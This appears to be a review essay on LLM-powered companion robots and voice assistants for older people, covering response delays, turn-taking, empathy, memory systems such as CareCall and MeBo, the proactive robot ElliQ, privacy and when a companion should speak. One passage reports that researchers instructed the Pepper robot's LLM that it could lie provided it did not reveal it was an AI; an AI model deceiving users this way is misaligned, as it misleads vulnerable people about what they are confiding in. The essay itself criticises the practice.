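Engagement, which two researchers rated from the videos by how much people talked, moved and showed emotion, did not differ significantly between the two groups. People showed more emotion in exchanges that went well, but the correlation was weak (0.28, or about 8% of the variation). The exact gains are uncertain because the groups were made up of different people and the success rates counted exchanges, several of which could come from one talkative person. Asking a hospital robot where the toilets are is also different from seeking company. Even so, the Paris result fits the Sota result. In both, an LLM greatly improved how well the robot followed what people said without making them visibly more engaged.

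Older people in London and Osaka raised the same problems with an LLM companion robot when researchers asked what would make one acceptable. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) reports on focus groups in which 17 people in London tried the robot, and on eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka who had it at home for a week. Both groups saw some value in it for lonely people. They talked about slow replies, turn-taking, control over the robot, its social presence and the limited depth of its conversation. They were also concerned about privacy, access and the replacement of human contact.

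The agreement between London and Osaka is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted the Osaka interviews into themes they had already drawn from London. This would have made a concern found only in Osaka harder to see. It is still informative that complaints about timing continued after a week at home.

### What newer speech systems may have fixed

The language models in these studies are old. GPT-3.5 once gave a Swedish participant the same sentence about swimming in the sea 12 times in a row. After the researchers moved to a newer version of the model and improved the rest of the system, identical replies fell from 12 per conversation to fewer than one. Such repetition is unlikely to be a problem with current LLMs.

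Long delays may also be disappearing. Some recent systems are "full-duplex", meaning that they can process incoming speech while they are talking. In benchmark tests, *HiThink Turn* (2026), a module that controls turn-taking, took an average of 0.625 seconds from end to end, and *DuplexSLA* (2026) responded in about 0.30 seconds. The best median for Sota, a robot tested in a room with older people, was 4.7 seconds. The different test conditions make the comparison rough, but the gap is large enough that most of the old delay is probably avoidable.

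Hesitation is a harder problem. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts a common benchmark to French, lists four skills that a spoken system needs:

- staying silent when the speaker pauses in mid-turn;
- making small listening noises such as "mm-hm" without taking over;
- replying promptly once the speaker has finished;
- coping when the speaker interrupts.

A companion that waits through a speaker's pauses may struggle to reply promptly. *HiPLEX* (2026) notes that a hesitation and a finished turn can both contain a short silence, so a system that relies on silence alone will sometimes misjudge whether the speaker has finished. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares two versions of a model called Diffuplex, one trained with a collection of fast-paced conversations and one without. The version trained with them replied much sooner but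 handled pauses less well, because it tended to respond to silence. The other waited until the meaning of the words suggested that the speaker had finished.

For an older person who speaks slowly, the second version would probably be the better companion, even though the first responds faster. Developers can train a system to handle pauses, and *DuplexSLA* averaged 94% accuracy across ordinary turns and turns with pauses. Open-source models without this training did very poorly on turns with pauses. Whether a companion interrupts its owner may therefore depend on whether its developers considered slow speakers.

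These tests do not measure every fault. A fast system can still mishear a person with dementia, and a quick answer is no help to someone who cannot hear it. Systems may also stay silent when a person needs a response but does not ask for one. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested whether cues such as false facts and hazards prompted a model to speak. As the title indicates, models were more likely to speak when invited than when someone needed help. A man who mentions in passing that he has taken his tablets twice needs a companion that responds at the right time and to what he said.

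### Talk about feelings

Faster speech would also do little about superficial talk, which depends more on what a companion says. Four of the first six Swedish participants thought the robot's conversation superficial. It asked about hobbies and favourite films, agreed with everything and changed the subject. When one woman mentioned Nobel laureates, it said it liked books by them too, so she asked which ones it read. She later said that a conversation about a prize-winning author needed someone who had read a few thousand books and had something interesting to say. Another woman thought it impolite to start with hobbies and would have preferred questions such as whether she had slept well or was in pain.

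Irfan and colleagues responded by rewriting the instructions to GPT-3.5 to make the robot Linda, an empathetic friend who listens, recognises feelings and asks about family and memories. Conversations became more varied, but about 70% of the talk was still informal chat and only 9% went deeper. Most participants (57%) did not think the robot was ready for their homes. Each conversation was a seven-minute first meeting, which would not usually go very deep between people either, so this is a weak test of how deep conversations with Linda might become after a month.

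How sympathetic a companion sounds depends partly on its instructions, which can be questionable. The Ghent team wanted Pepper to be warm and not keep mentioning that it had no feelings, so they told the LLM that it could lie as long as it did not reveal that it was an AI language model. A person who feels understood by such a robot has been misled about what is responding to them.

Reading someone's feelings is harder still for a robot. Furhat did not process people's words until they stopped talking, so it smiled and raised its eyebrows at random while they spoke. It could have smiled while someone described a funeral. Cameras may not solve this soon. Robohub describes a review in which systems that detect emotion from faces did worst on older faces, and anger and neutral expressions were among those they recognised least reliably. A companion that often mistakes a neutral older face for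 an unhappy one could be tiresome.

*Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology and other universities, explores what older people would want from a companion that could judge their mood. The researchers interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78, made up of eleven couples and one woman on her own. One person in each of the twelve households had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The interviews used "speed dating", a design research method in which people see a quick series of possible designs and discuss what they like and what they would not accept.

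The participants saw storyboards in which a fictional household robot, Rosey, gave an everyday reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. GPT-4 had written four explanations for each scene. For a reminder to stretch, Rosey referred in one explanation to an earlier conversation in which the person had mentioned feeling sore. In another, it cited smartwatch data showing that the person had spent more than an hour on the couch. In the third, it inferred from a quiet morning that it was time to move, and in the last it said only that it was about 85% confident.

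For everyday reminders, people gave the most favourable ratings to explanations that recalled earlier conversations. One woman compared that version of Rosey to a "motherly figure". In emergencies, they preferred evidence from sensors, given in as few words as possible. One man said he would be angry if Rosey were too sweet to him while his kitchen might be on fire. A woman whose husband had left the stove on thought that repeated, over-polite warnings would make him feel worse about his memory.

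How the companion should talk depended on the person's mood as well as on danger. A man with mild cognitive impairment said he would want Rosey to talk like a person after a hard day, but to get to the point when all was well. Even in a crisis, he thought, someone calm might want a plan, while someone in tears would need comfort. Participants also wanted a short explanation first, and more if they asked. One compared single, closed statements to website chatbots that end the conversation as soon as a customer sounds annoyed.

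Confidence scores did worst in both settings. "If she says she's 92% confident, I want to know based on what," one woman said. Designers often add such scores to help people decide how far to rely on a system, but here they mostly lowered trust. A few participants with technical backgrounds were more tolerant of them. Sensor evidence did better but still raised doubts. One man said his watch became unreliable when he sweated, and wondered whether Rosey would know that it was wrong. He and his wife suggested, among other things, that Rosey admit the reading might be mistaken and ask how he felt.

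The participants were reacting to drawings while a researcher read the explanations aloud, and nobody was in danger or crying. All of them came from one clinical programme that lets people with MCI try new technology.

### Warmth, evidence and trust

A larger follow-up experiment tested some of these preferences. For *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) recruited 140 older Americans online, with an average age of 66. The participants watched an interactive cartoon in which a voice assistant, Robin, gave an older man living alone reminders and alerts and explained them. GPT-5 wrote the explanations, and a synthetic voice, slowed by 10%, read them all in the same neutral tone.

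The researchers randomly assigned 35 people to each of four versions of Robin: warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved. Every participant heard explanations based on past conversations and others based on sensors, for both reminders and emergencies. When reminding people to take out the rubbish, the warm Robin said it "thought a reminder now might be helpful". The blunt Robin gave the same facts and ended with "take it out now."

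People trusted the warm Robin more than the blunt one. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the warm version would have the higher trust score about two times in three, counting ties as half. The warm version also scored higher for empathy, likeability, reliance, satisfaction with the explanations and intention to adopt, but not for perceived intelligence. Whether Robin was outgoing or reserved made no overall difference.

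The experiment had no neutral version of Robin, so it can't show whether warmth raised trust or rudeness lowered it. Comments suggest that rudeness accounted for much of the difference, since people described the blunt version as "condescending", "snarky" and "nagging". Rudeness may also explain why the advantage of warmth was about the same for emergencies as for reminders, even though people in the interviews said they wanted directness in an emergency. Someone may want few words in an emergency and still object to being bossed about.

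The experiment supports what interviewees said about sensor evidence, which raised trust in emergencies by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But for everyday reminders the two kinds of explanation did equally well, so the interviewees' liking for a companion that recalls earlier conversations did not show up in the larger group. Being remembered may matter more to someone who imagines living with Rosey than to someone who watches a stranger's assistant for half an hour. Most of the 140 participants had used voice assistants before, and the researchers expect them to be more comfortable with technology than many people who might have a companion at home.

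The type of evidence Robin cited affected trust in only some versions of it. In emergencies, people trusted the reserved version about half a point more when it cited sensor data, such as a smoke detector, than when it cited a past conversation. The increase was slightly smaller for the blunt version, and there was no detectable difference for the warm and outgoing ones. If that holds for real companions, a kind manner could lead people to trust an alert more than its evidence justifies. The experiment could not test how far this goes because none of Robin's explanations was designed to be false.

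## Does it help if the companion remembers a person's life and tastes?

Researchers made Sota, a tabletop robot, much easier to talk to, yet people still felt only modest companionship. The researchers suspected that a lack of shared memories was part of the reason, and studies of companions with a memory lend this some support. Many people are pleased when a companion asks about the bad knee they mentioned last week, but the question also shows them that it keeps a record of what they tell it.

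### How a companion remembers

An LLM keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to save what a person says and feed it back in later. Past conversations soon become too long to feed back whole, so developers usually have the software save notes instead.

CareCall, a South Korean service, uses an LLM to telephone people who live alone, once a week for two or three minutes. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes how its memory works. After each call, an LLM summarises what the person said about five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visit. The software then updates its existing notes. For example, if a man says he has finished treatment for his leg, it removes the note about his clinic visits. In the next call, the LLM receives the notes along with the conversation so far,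 so it can ask "How does your leg feel?" It isn't required to use the notes and often doesn't.

MeBo, the voice companion for talking over memories, stores much more than CareCall, so it has to choose which notes to use in each reply. If someone mentions that their family went to the beach every summer, the software searches for notes with a similar meaning, even if the words differ, and might find one about learning to swim. It then ranks these with other notes, putting unfinished matters first, so last week's sore knee comes above the swimming lessons. An LLM writes the reply from the ranked notes. Afterwards, when nobody is waiting, other programs pick out new facts, worries and plans from what the person said, compare them with the existing notes and file them.

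Putting the knee first could be considerate or jarring, depending on how much the person was enjoying the story about the beach.

### How remembering goes wrong

Some notes are false because the speech recogniser misheard or the LLM filled a gap with something plausible. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI characters and companions, though not older people in particular. One had to correct a romantic past that the AI had invented for a character. Another found that the AI had put their academic details into material about someone else. Notes also go out of date, as when a companion still had a cold on record weeks after the person had recovered. An older person with a failing memory may be less able to spot such errors, and may even come to accept the companion's version.

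Accurate recall can also cause problems if the companion repeats people's words. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cox and others on how a chatbot should refer to earlier conversations. When it quoted or paraphrased what people had said, they found it more engaging and intelligent but worried more about privacy. When it made only vague allusions, they doubted that it had understood them and were reluctant to give details of their health habits. Frequent repetition also becomes tiresome. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees had given a character a green agate watch, and the AI kept making a fuss about it.

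The most hurtful mistakes involve painful or private subjects. One interviewee's companion kept returning to the details of a bad experience after the person tried to change the subject. Even a kind question can come at a bad time. Another interviewee was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had felt low two days earlier.

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving LLMs a set of checks to apply before using any note. The LLM checks whose information it is, whether it is still true, whether the person has allowed this use, whether it would improve the reply, why now is the right time to use it, and how much it can fairly conclude from the note. It can then ignore the note, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask permission first. Five LLMs answered 80 invented messages with and without the checks, and two other LLMs judged each pair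 of answers without being told which was which. One judge preferred the answer with the checks in 37% of pairs and the answer without them in 21%. The other judge's figures were 51% and 28%, and the remaining pairs were ties. The benefit was unclear for two of the five LLMs, GPT and Claude.

No people rated the answers, so the result is weak evidence of what users would like. In one of the failures, the notes recorded two worries, a late project and a lease renewal, and the person wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake. Without the checks, the LLM named both worries and asked which one the person meant, but with the checks it said it couldn't tell and asked the person to explain. Someone who had already described both worries at length would take this tact for forgetfulness.

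### What memory did for CareCall's users

CareCall grew out of concern in South Korea about lonely deaths. Its users range in age from their forties to their eighties, and most have low incomes. Public officers check the recordings and contact anyone who reports skipping meals, sleeping badly or feeling ill.

The service had no memory until September 2022. Jo and colleagues compared 676 calls to 81 people who used that version with 576 calls to 66 people who began after memory was added, all from the first ten weeks of use. People gave details about their health in 59% of calls with memory and 27% of calls without, and details about their medical care in 32% and 14%. They expressed appreciation in 88% of calls with memory and 50% without. Calls averaged 88 seconds with memory and 75 seconds without.

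Those gaps probably overstate the effect of memory. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the two groups took their calls in different seasons, with ChatGPT appearing during the second. A bigger problem is that the researchers left 27 people out of the memory group because CareCall had never asked them a question based on memory. It can ask one only if the person has said something worth noting, so those 27 were probably among the least talkative, while the other group kept its quiet members.

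The interviews and transcripts give some support to the idea that memory had an effect. Before CareCall had memory, a man who had told it about being in hospital with diabetes had to explain again why he was seeing a doctor. A woman told it to "stop playing the recording" and hung up on the next four calls without speaking. After CareCall gained memory, one woman laughed and asked how it could possibly have remembered her physical therapist, and another was delighted to hear the names of her dogs. Of the nine people the researchers interviewed, an 81-year-old woman pointed out that even your family can't remember everything, and a 76-year-old man said he sometimes put off errands to be home for his Tuesday call.

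People also told CareCall more over the weeks. In his fourth call, one man asked angrily whether he was talking to an answering machine. In his ninth, after questions about his back, he mentioned that he was taking psychiatric medication. The service counts such disclosures as a success because its officers can help only with problems they know about. Disclosure benefits the man if somebody acts on what he said or if he felt better for saying it, but the number of disclosures doesn't measure either of these.

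Memory also narrowed the conversation. CareCall's developers had given health the highest priority, and each call could have at most 15 exchanges. People with the memory version gave details of physical activity in 12% of calls, compared with 22% without it. Hobbies came up in 3% of calls with memory and 7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion that mostly remembers health problems will mostly talk about them, which is reasonable for a health check but a poor basis for friendship.

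Chronic illness was the most awkward topic. CareCall told an 86-year-old woman with back pain that she would feel better "in no time". She replied that she was too old to get better, but it kept asking about her back in later calls. It asked another woman about teeth she had lost years ago. A 61-year-old interviewee opposed the whole idea of memory. He said people like him always have something wrong with them, and he would rather the machine pretended not to know.

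A 65-year-old man was impressed when CareCall asked how his clinic visit had gone, but he found it too personal when it asked which medicine he took. Memory was associated with more disclosure on average, but this man began to disclose less, saying "I'm doing alright" to avoid such questions. He suggested that CareCall ask whether he had taken his medication, without mentioning his blood pressure.

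Jo and colleagues suggest that CareCall ask people with chronic conditions how they manage and what helps, instead of whether they are better, but they did not test this.

### MeBo: a year of memories in one session

*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* describes a study that began with a plan for a "Memory Box" that would prompt older people to reminisce and store what they said. Eleven people aged 63 to 78 in the United States each joined a 90-minute video call. They looked at four storyboards, sorted cards showing themes and reminders such as childhood and songs, made up a personality for the device and listed features they wanted.

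They had plenty to say about photographs and recordings, but were just as interested in what the box would be like to talk to. The researchers drew four design strategies from the sessions and renamed the device MeBo:

- It should be good company, which includes listening more than it talks. One storyboard showed people enjoying music, and a participant thought the device should "know to shut up" and let them dance.
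- A photograph, song or place should open a conversation. Participants did not want a large collection of media for its own sake.
- Relatives should be able to add pictures and details, and receive stories in return, because families do much of their remembering together.
- Each conversation should build on earlier ones, and the user should be able to see and control what the device keeps.

The finished MeBo sorts memories into ten life chapters and can take on any of four characters. Users can let relatives view or edit their material and can withdraw that permission. A dashboard labels every note either "You said this" or "MeBo noticed", so users can tell their own words from the software's guesses.

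Another 20 people, aged 66 to 78, then tried MeBo in 90-minute sessions on Zoom. To simulate a year of use, the researchers used eight cards that followed Alex Mitchell, a fictional 65-year-old, from the first day with MeBo to about twelve months later. They loaded the account in advance with Alex's family details, a photograph of a garden and a wedding song. Participants played Alex but talked about their own pasts.

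Participants liked MeBo very much. It scored 87.75 on the System Usability Scale, far above average. They also rated it highly for sociability (4.12 out of 5), enjoyment (4.24), and understanding and trust (82.8 out of 100). Participants also rated their feelings before and after the session.

| Measure and range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (10 to 50) | 39.80 | 42.50 |
| Negative feelings (10 to 50) | 11.85 | 10.55 |
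| Social connection at that moment (1 to 7) | 6.20 | 6.45 |
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 4.35 | 4.20 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, but the change in loneliness was not. The researchers describe the two changes in mood as large because they divided the average change by the spread of individual changes. For positive feelings, that is 2.70 divided by about 2.4, or 1.14. This ratio is high because most people improved slightly, but the average rise was only about a quarter of a point on each of ten five-point questions. Participants were already cheerful, well connected and not very lonely, so MeBo had little room to improve their mood, and the study provides little evidence about lonely people.

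Many of their comments were about MeBo following what they said. One man said that MeBo "grabbed onto something" and kept asking about it. A woman felt "very heard". When asked about Sunday dinners, one person described the smell of a grandmother's roast filling the house after church. Another was telling a story about a protest against the Vietnam War and the argument it caused at home, and stopped partway through to ask MeBo to put it in the journal. The detail of the entry amazed them. Someone who tends to jumble their stories liked seeing their life in order.

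None of this made them think it was a person. One man praised its sensitive listening but also said that it was mimicking sympathy, and that an odd reply now and then opened "a little crack" in the illusion.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether MeBo cheered people up more than an hour with a photograph album or a patient grandchild would have. One participant attributed the emotion to the memories themselves, though he said he wouldn't have reached them without MeBo. The high scores are also weak evidence about long-term memory. MeBo could return to stories that participants had told earlier in the session, but the history it seemed to have gathered over months was Alex's. It never brought up something a participant had said six months earlier, which might have been touching, wrong or unwelcome. CareCall, a much simpler system, remembered its users' own ailments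 over actual weeks, and its users complained more than MeBo's did.

### Tastes and personalities

CareCall and MeBo mostly remember events and conditions. A companion might also learn how someone likes to talk and what they enjoy, but there is less evidence on this. Shahid (2025), in *Exploring Older Adults Perceptions of Personalities of LLM-Powered Conversational Companions*, built an LLM companion into a smart speaker and gave it different personalities. Older adults tried them in the laboratory and at home, and gave feedback through ratings, diaries and interviews. They could tell the personalities apart, but different people preferred different ones, both in the short sessions and over longer use. Shahid concludes that people should be able to choose their companion's personality.

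People in MeBo's co-design sessions wanted different things from the conversation, which may be one reason for the disagreement. Their ideas for a personality fell into four types: a witty guide, a historian, a best friend and a calm companion. A witty guide may not suit someone who wants to talk about a late husband. Even people who used the same system described it very differently. One called MeBo a "verbal photo album" and another a "talking dog".

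In the experiment with the cartoon assistant Robin, older people on average trusted a warm version more than a blunt one. That is useful for setting a default, but some people find warmth tiresome. One MeBo participant complained about its "over-enthusiastic" delivery. Choosing a character was the highest-rated of nine MeBo features, at 83.6 out of 100, although the lowest still scored 75.7. Another participant thought that many options would confuse older people and that a few presets would be enough.

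A companion that infers a person's tastes may turn a passing remark into a rule. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees asked for an iced drink, and the companion, relying on an older preference, told them not to have anything cold. Another complained that the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Explicit corrections from users could help.

Older people have made similar points about suggestions. *Not in the Café*, by LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, reports on discussion groups held in 2025 with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an American independent living facility, where older people have their own homes but share common areas and activities. One resident would accept a reminder about yoga only if she had been going for the past five weeks. A prototype also suggested an activity some distance away after the person talking to it had asked,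 in the same conversation, for something close to home.

### Who else gets to know

Other people could also read the notes that make a companion feel familiar. LaRubbio and colleagues showed the residents drawings of a companion that had learned about its owner. In one, an older woman starts eating cake in front of her son, and the companion reminds her that her doctor says she is pre-diabetic. In another, it tells visiting relatives that she hasn't been to a community event for over a week. One resident called this "tattling" and said she hadn't moved there to report to her family. Another said that her health was her business and not her friends'. A third did not want "that contraption" in the café at all.

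They objected more to the companion saying these things in front of others than to its knowing them. Praise was more welcome, and one resident would have been glad to hear it say how good it was to see them at yoga. Some also feared that criminals could use a companion for fraud, or that its designers could use it to influence their political views.

MeBo's participants thought more about companies and heirs. One asked whether a firm would make money from the stories. Another had noticed advertisements for things he had just mentioned to a friend at dinner, and feared that someone could use what he confessed to MeBo to manipulate him. But he liked the idea of leaving his daughter an account of his life, and said that MeBo "leaves a piece of you behind". He would want to tidy it up first because he saw the recorded conversations as "the rough draft of me". A 67-year-old woman wanted to record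 moments with her granddaughter because she wouldn't be around forever. Another participant had never told their daughters about parts of their life and did not intend to.

An older person may therefore want a companion to remember a story, keep it from the family for now and pass on a better version later. A single switch for sharing with family doesn't allow this. The company that runs the companion may also close before the person dies. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, its users lost the companion and their history with it. The MeBo researchers recommend that people be able to take a copy of their memories elsewhere.

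The controls residents asked for depended on what they had seen. They wanted the companion to get their consent before collecting information, wanted to decide what it could say in front of others, and often suggested unplugging it. LaRubbio and colleagues report no requests to see, correct or delete stored notes. Their prototypes kept nothing about anyone between sessions, and the drawings were about what a companion might say, so the residents had little reason to think about notes.

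MeBo's users had a dashboard, and most valued being able to change what MeBo stored and decide who could see it. One trusted it "significantly more" because they could delete anything. But these participants were approving a feature the researchers had built and shown them, which is weaker evidence than an unprompted request. Among Guo and colleagues' interviewees, who were not chosen for their age, three talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what a companion had stored, and one wanted it to ask before using a memory. Asking every time would be a nuisance, and the question can bring up the subject the person wanted to avoid.

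Deleting information can be risky in a service like CareCall. If a man erases what he said about chest pains because it embarrasses him, the officer who would have telephoned him may never find out. Jo and colleagues therefore doubt that a public health service can offer the same controls as a private companion. If it can't, it should at least tell users, before they discuss their health, that officials may hear the call.

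People also may not control every copy of the notes. In the co-design sessions, one participant would accept a memory device only if it had no connection to an online AI, which they expected would sooner or later collect data. The researchers' MeBo uses outside companies' models to recognise speech, write replies and read them aloud, and it keeps a backup in the cloud. Someone can delete a story from the dashboard, but those companies may still keep some of it, depending on their terms.

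## When does a companion that speaks first become an intrusion?

Most chatbots and voice assistants wait for the user to speak. A proactive companion starts conversations itself, for example by asking about a sore knee it has a note of. This gives it a chance of reaching a man who stopped ringing his friends after his wife died and who may not feel like talking to a loudspeaker either. A companion that only answers could sit in his living room for months without a word from him. But a proactive one may also talk over the end of a television drama, wake him from a nap or ask about his constipation while his sister is visiting.

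### ElliQ, a robot that speaks first

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is one of the few talking companions that older people have lived with for months outside a research project. It looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen and swivels towards the person when it talks. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) report that 15 programmes run by North American health and ageing organisations had placed it in people's homes for free. Company staff, including the chief executive, Dor Skuler, co-wrote the paper, so much of it is the company's own account.

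ElliQ reminds people to take their medicine, tells them the weather and the news, checks how they are feeling and suggests a walk, a memory game or a video call to a relative, all without being asked. Its software monitors the surroundings through a camera and microphone, then weighs the person's usual behaviour, their apparent mood, their response to earlier suggestions and the time of day. *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ’s core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025) quotes Skuler as saying that this produces a confidence score, which determines how forward the robot will be. At its most forward, ElliQ turns to the person and starts talking, but at other times it may only flash something on its screen or switch on a light. Intuition Robotics adjusted how often ElliQ speaks after testing it with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in 2018 and 2019, but did not publish those results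 in a journal.

Skuler told Wessling that ElliQ starts about 60% of its interactions. In January 2026 he told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), for *Negotiating independence*, that a good health provider contacts its patients once a month and "we do it 45 times a day". If the two figures count the same thing, ElliQ starts about 27 interactions a day, or one about every 35 minutes between breakfast and bedtime. Broadbent and colleagues mention prompts only "several times a day", so the company may be counting small things, such as a light coming on. The 60% and 45-a-day figures both come from the company, and neither measures how often people ignored the robot or told it to be quiet.

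The most widely quoted result on ElliQ comes from a survey of 173 people who had used it for at least 30 days. In the survey, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people. There was no control group, so we don't know how they would have felt without the robot after nine months, the average time since they had registered. The 173 were 62% of the 278 people the company approached, and they had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't answer. If none of the others felt less lonely, the figure for all 278 would be about 50%. The 30-day minimum also probably left out anyone who returned the robot in the first two weeks because it talked too much.

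The robot itself presented the survey. In the company's earlier tests, many users had come to think of ElliQ as a friend, and some people would find it hard to tell a friend that it hadn't helped. Later figures have similar weaknesses. The New York State Office for the Aging reported what Broadbent and colleagues call a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, some of them from the original 173. This probably means that 95% said they felt less lonely, which is a much smaller claim. In a more recent company survey, 93% said that ElliQ helped reduce their loneliness.

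ElliQ's habit of starting conversations surprised or annoyed some users. Broadbent and colleagues mention this as one of the difficulties of introducing the robot, but don't say how many users reacted this way. They also say the company can judge a person's trust in ElliQ by how often, how regularly and how deeply they talk to it. By that measure, a woman who answers twenty prompts a day out of politeness would count as trusting the robot a great deal.

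### Waiting against speaking first

Every user in the ElliQ survey had a robot that speaks first, so the survey can't show whether speaking first helps. To test this, Ring, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, placed an animated character on a computer in the homes of 14 older adults for a week. It could talk about the weather and exercise and tell funny stories. One version started a conversation when a motion sensor detected someone nearby, while the other waited for the person to begin. The version that spoke first eased loneliness more, according to participants' own reports.

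*An Always-On Companion for Isolated Older Adults* (Sidner, Bickmore and colleagues, 2013), from the same project, adds that participants did not find the character intrusive and that almost all of them had a short conversation with it every day. This is the most direct evidence that a companion that speaks first can do some good, but it is limited. Ring and colleagues call the study an exploratory pilot, and fourteen people are very few for comparing two versions. A week is also too short to show whether a computer's jokes, charming at first, become irritating over time.

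A companion triggered by a motion sensor won't interrupt someone asleep in an armchair, but it can't distinguish someone pottering about from someone hurrying to answer the door. The system the project later built also had a camera, and it began talking when it detected movement nearby followed by a face. It stopped mid-sentence if the person touched the screen. If they didn't reply, it repeated itself, which is helpful for someone hard of hearing but annoying for someone on the phone.

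That system also limited what the character could bring up. It estimated how close the person and the character were, and the estimate rose when they did things together and fell after a few days without contact. Each activity required a minimum level of closeness. The researchers intended talk about the weather and card games to come before anything more personal, because a question about your family from someone you have just met is intrusive even if you are free to talk.

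### Company for one person, nagging for another

Older people who see the same robot can react in opposite ways. Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, visited 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city. They asked what sort of company each person liked, then showed about a minute of video of each of three robots. The first was ElliQ, the second was Vector, a toy-like robot on caterpillar tracks that can answer questions, and the third was Biscuit, a furry robot dog that wags its tail and doesn't talk.

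Beth, who was 80 and very lonely, often sat in her wheelchair in the front yard hoping that someone would stop to chat. She thought ElliQ would be a comfort because "it breaks the silence of the day". Sarah, 66, also liked the idea of something like a person in the house. That idea put off Stephanie, 74, who said "like, no thanks", and Gwen, 89, who described herself as a lifelong loner and didn't want to talk to anybody. The researchers suggest that people who find human company tiring are also quicker to find a talking robot intrusive.

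The evidence from these 16 people is only suggestive, but it casts doubt on the advice of Broadbent and colleagues, who report that ElliQ suits older people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. That description fits Gwen as well as it fits Beth, who longs for conversation. An agency deciding whom to offer a proactive robot would do better to ask whether the person wants more company.

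Some complaints were about how ElliQ spoke. Louise thought it sounded "a bit rude", Joan disliked its tone of voice, and Craig objected that it "talks all the time". The film may partly explain these reactions, since an advertisement has to fit several reminders and suggestions into a minute, a pace few people would enjoy all day. A developer could also soften the voice fairly easily.

Some people feared losing control as well as being interrupted. Lisa called the reminders "nagging". Brianne said that if the robot kept interrupting and telling her what to do, she might want to "get an axe and cut it up". She already got much the same information from Google when she chose to look for it. Sarah would have bought a robot like ElliQ, but she too worried about "losing control" if it organised her life. Several others who criticised ElliQ still thought its reminders would be useful.

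People found the robots patronising for different reasons. Vector seemed patronising mostly because of its toy-like look and cute noises. "You're an adult," Stephanie said. ElliQ seemed patronising because it was a machine that talked as though it were a person, and Craig thought himself "a bit more intelligent than that". Biscuit made Stephanie angry on behalf of older people in general, but many of the others loved it, partly because they would be in charge. Brianne imagined picking it up and dragging it around. Calvin, who was very lonely, liked the idea of company only when he wanted it. People saw Biscuit after ElliQ and in a warm BBC news report, both of which probably made them like it more.

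People who had worked hard to stay independent also worried about getting help. Jerry, 78, did odd jobs for a café to get himself out of the house, and thought a device to switch his lights on and off could make him lazier. Carmen, 82, imagined a visitor finding her talking to a robot, deciding she was "going off her rocker" and concluding that it was time for her to move. She was half joking, but the risk is serious for someone who wants to stay in her own home.

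Coghlan and colleagues cite an Israeli study, also based on videos, in which older people again felt that an assistant like ElliQ could threaten their control and independence. People in both studies might have felt differently after living with the robot and learning how to silence it.

### Talkative in the morning, quiet when friends visit

Many people would want a companion to take the lead at some times and not at others. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, asked about this in group discussions with 28 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86. In each of four workshops, the group watched a researcher talk to the Furhat robot for two minutes, then discussed six everyday scenes, including an older woman sitting sadly in her kitchen, a man getting out of bed and three friends playing cards.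 Participants tried the robot themselves shortly afterwards.

Participants wanted the robot to draw out the woman in the kitchen by asking one question after another until she had put her worries into words. One man compared this to a "therapy call". In the morning, they expected the robot to speak first, giving the weather, offering the news and reminding the listener that the doctor's appointment was at one o'clock.

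During a card game with friends, the companion should stay out of the conversation. "When I have my friends at home, I think it should be quiet," one man said. One woman would let the players consult it if they disagreed about a fact, so they would decide whether it spoke. After the visitors left, the owner might like to talk over the evening with it, including any jealousy or hurt feelings.

A robot that can discuss the evening must have listened to it, so it would be intrusive even if it kept quiet. The friends at the table would be talking in front of a microphone they hadn't agreed to. Some participants saw a difficulty here, and one woman said that without safeguards you might have to "censor yourself all the time".

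The participants were describing their wishes for an ideal robot. Whenever they asked whether it could do something, the researchers said yes, so that current technology wouldn't limit their ideas. Most participants also lived with a partner (22 of the 28) and tended to picture the lonely user as someone else, such as a parent in their nineties. The woman in the kitchen might feel differently about a machine that keeps asking her what is wrong.

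### A rule for choosing the moment

Horvitz, a computer scientist, set out principles for software that can take the initiative. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (Edwards, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of them. Two are that the software should consider what the person is paying attention to, and that it should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting when it is unsure what they want. A companion with something to say can follow both by using a simple rule.

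Let p be the chance that the moment is welcome. If it is, the person gains a benefit B. If it isn't, they bear a cost C, such as a broken nap. If the companion stays silent, nothing changes. The average gain from speaking is then

pB − (1 − p)C

This is greater than zero, and speaking is worthwhile, when

p > C / (B + C)

The values in this table are invented. They assume that a bad interruption costs four times as much when friends are visiting.

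| Message | Situation | B | C | Speak if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine reminder | Alone | 10 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Small talk | Alone | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Medicine reminder | Friends visiting | 10 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Small talk | Friends visiting | 1 | 8 | 0.89 |

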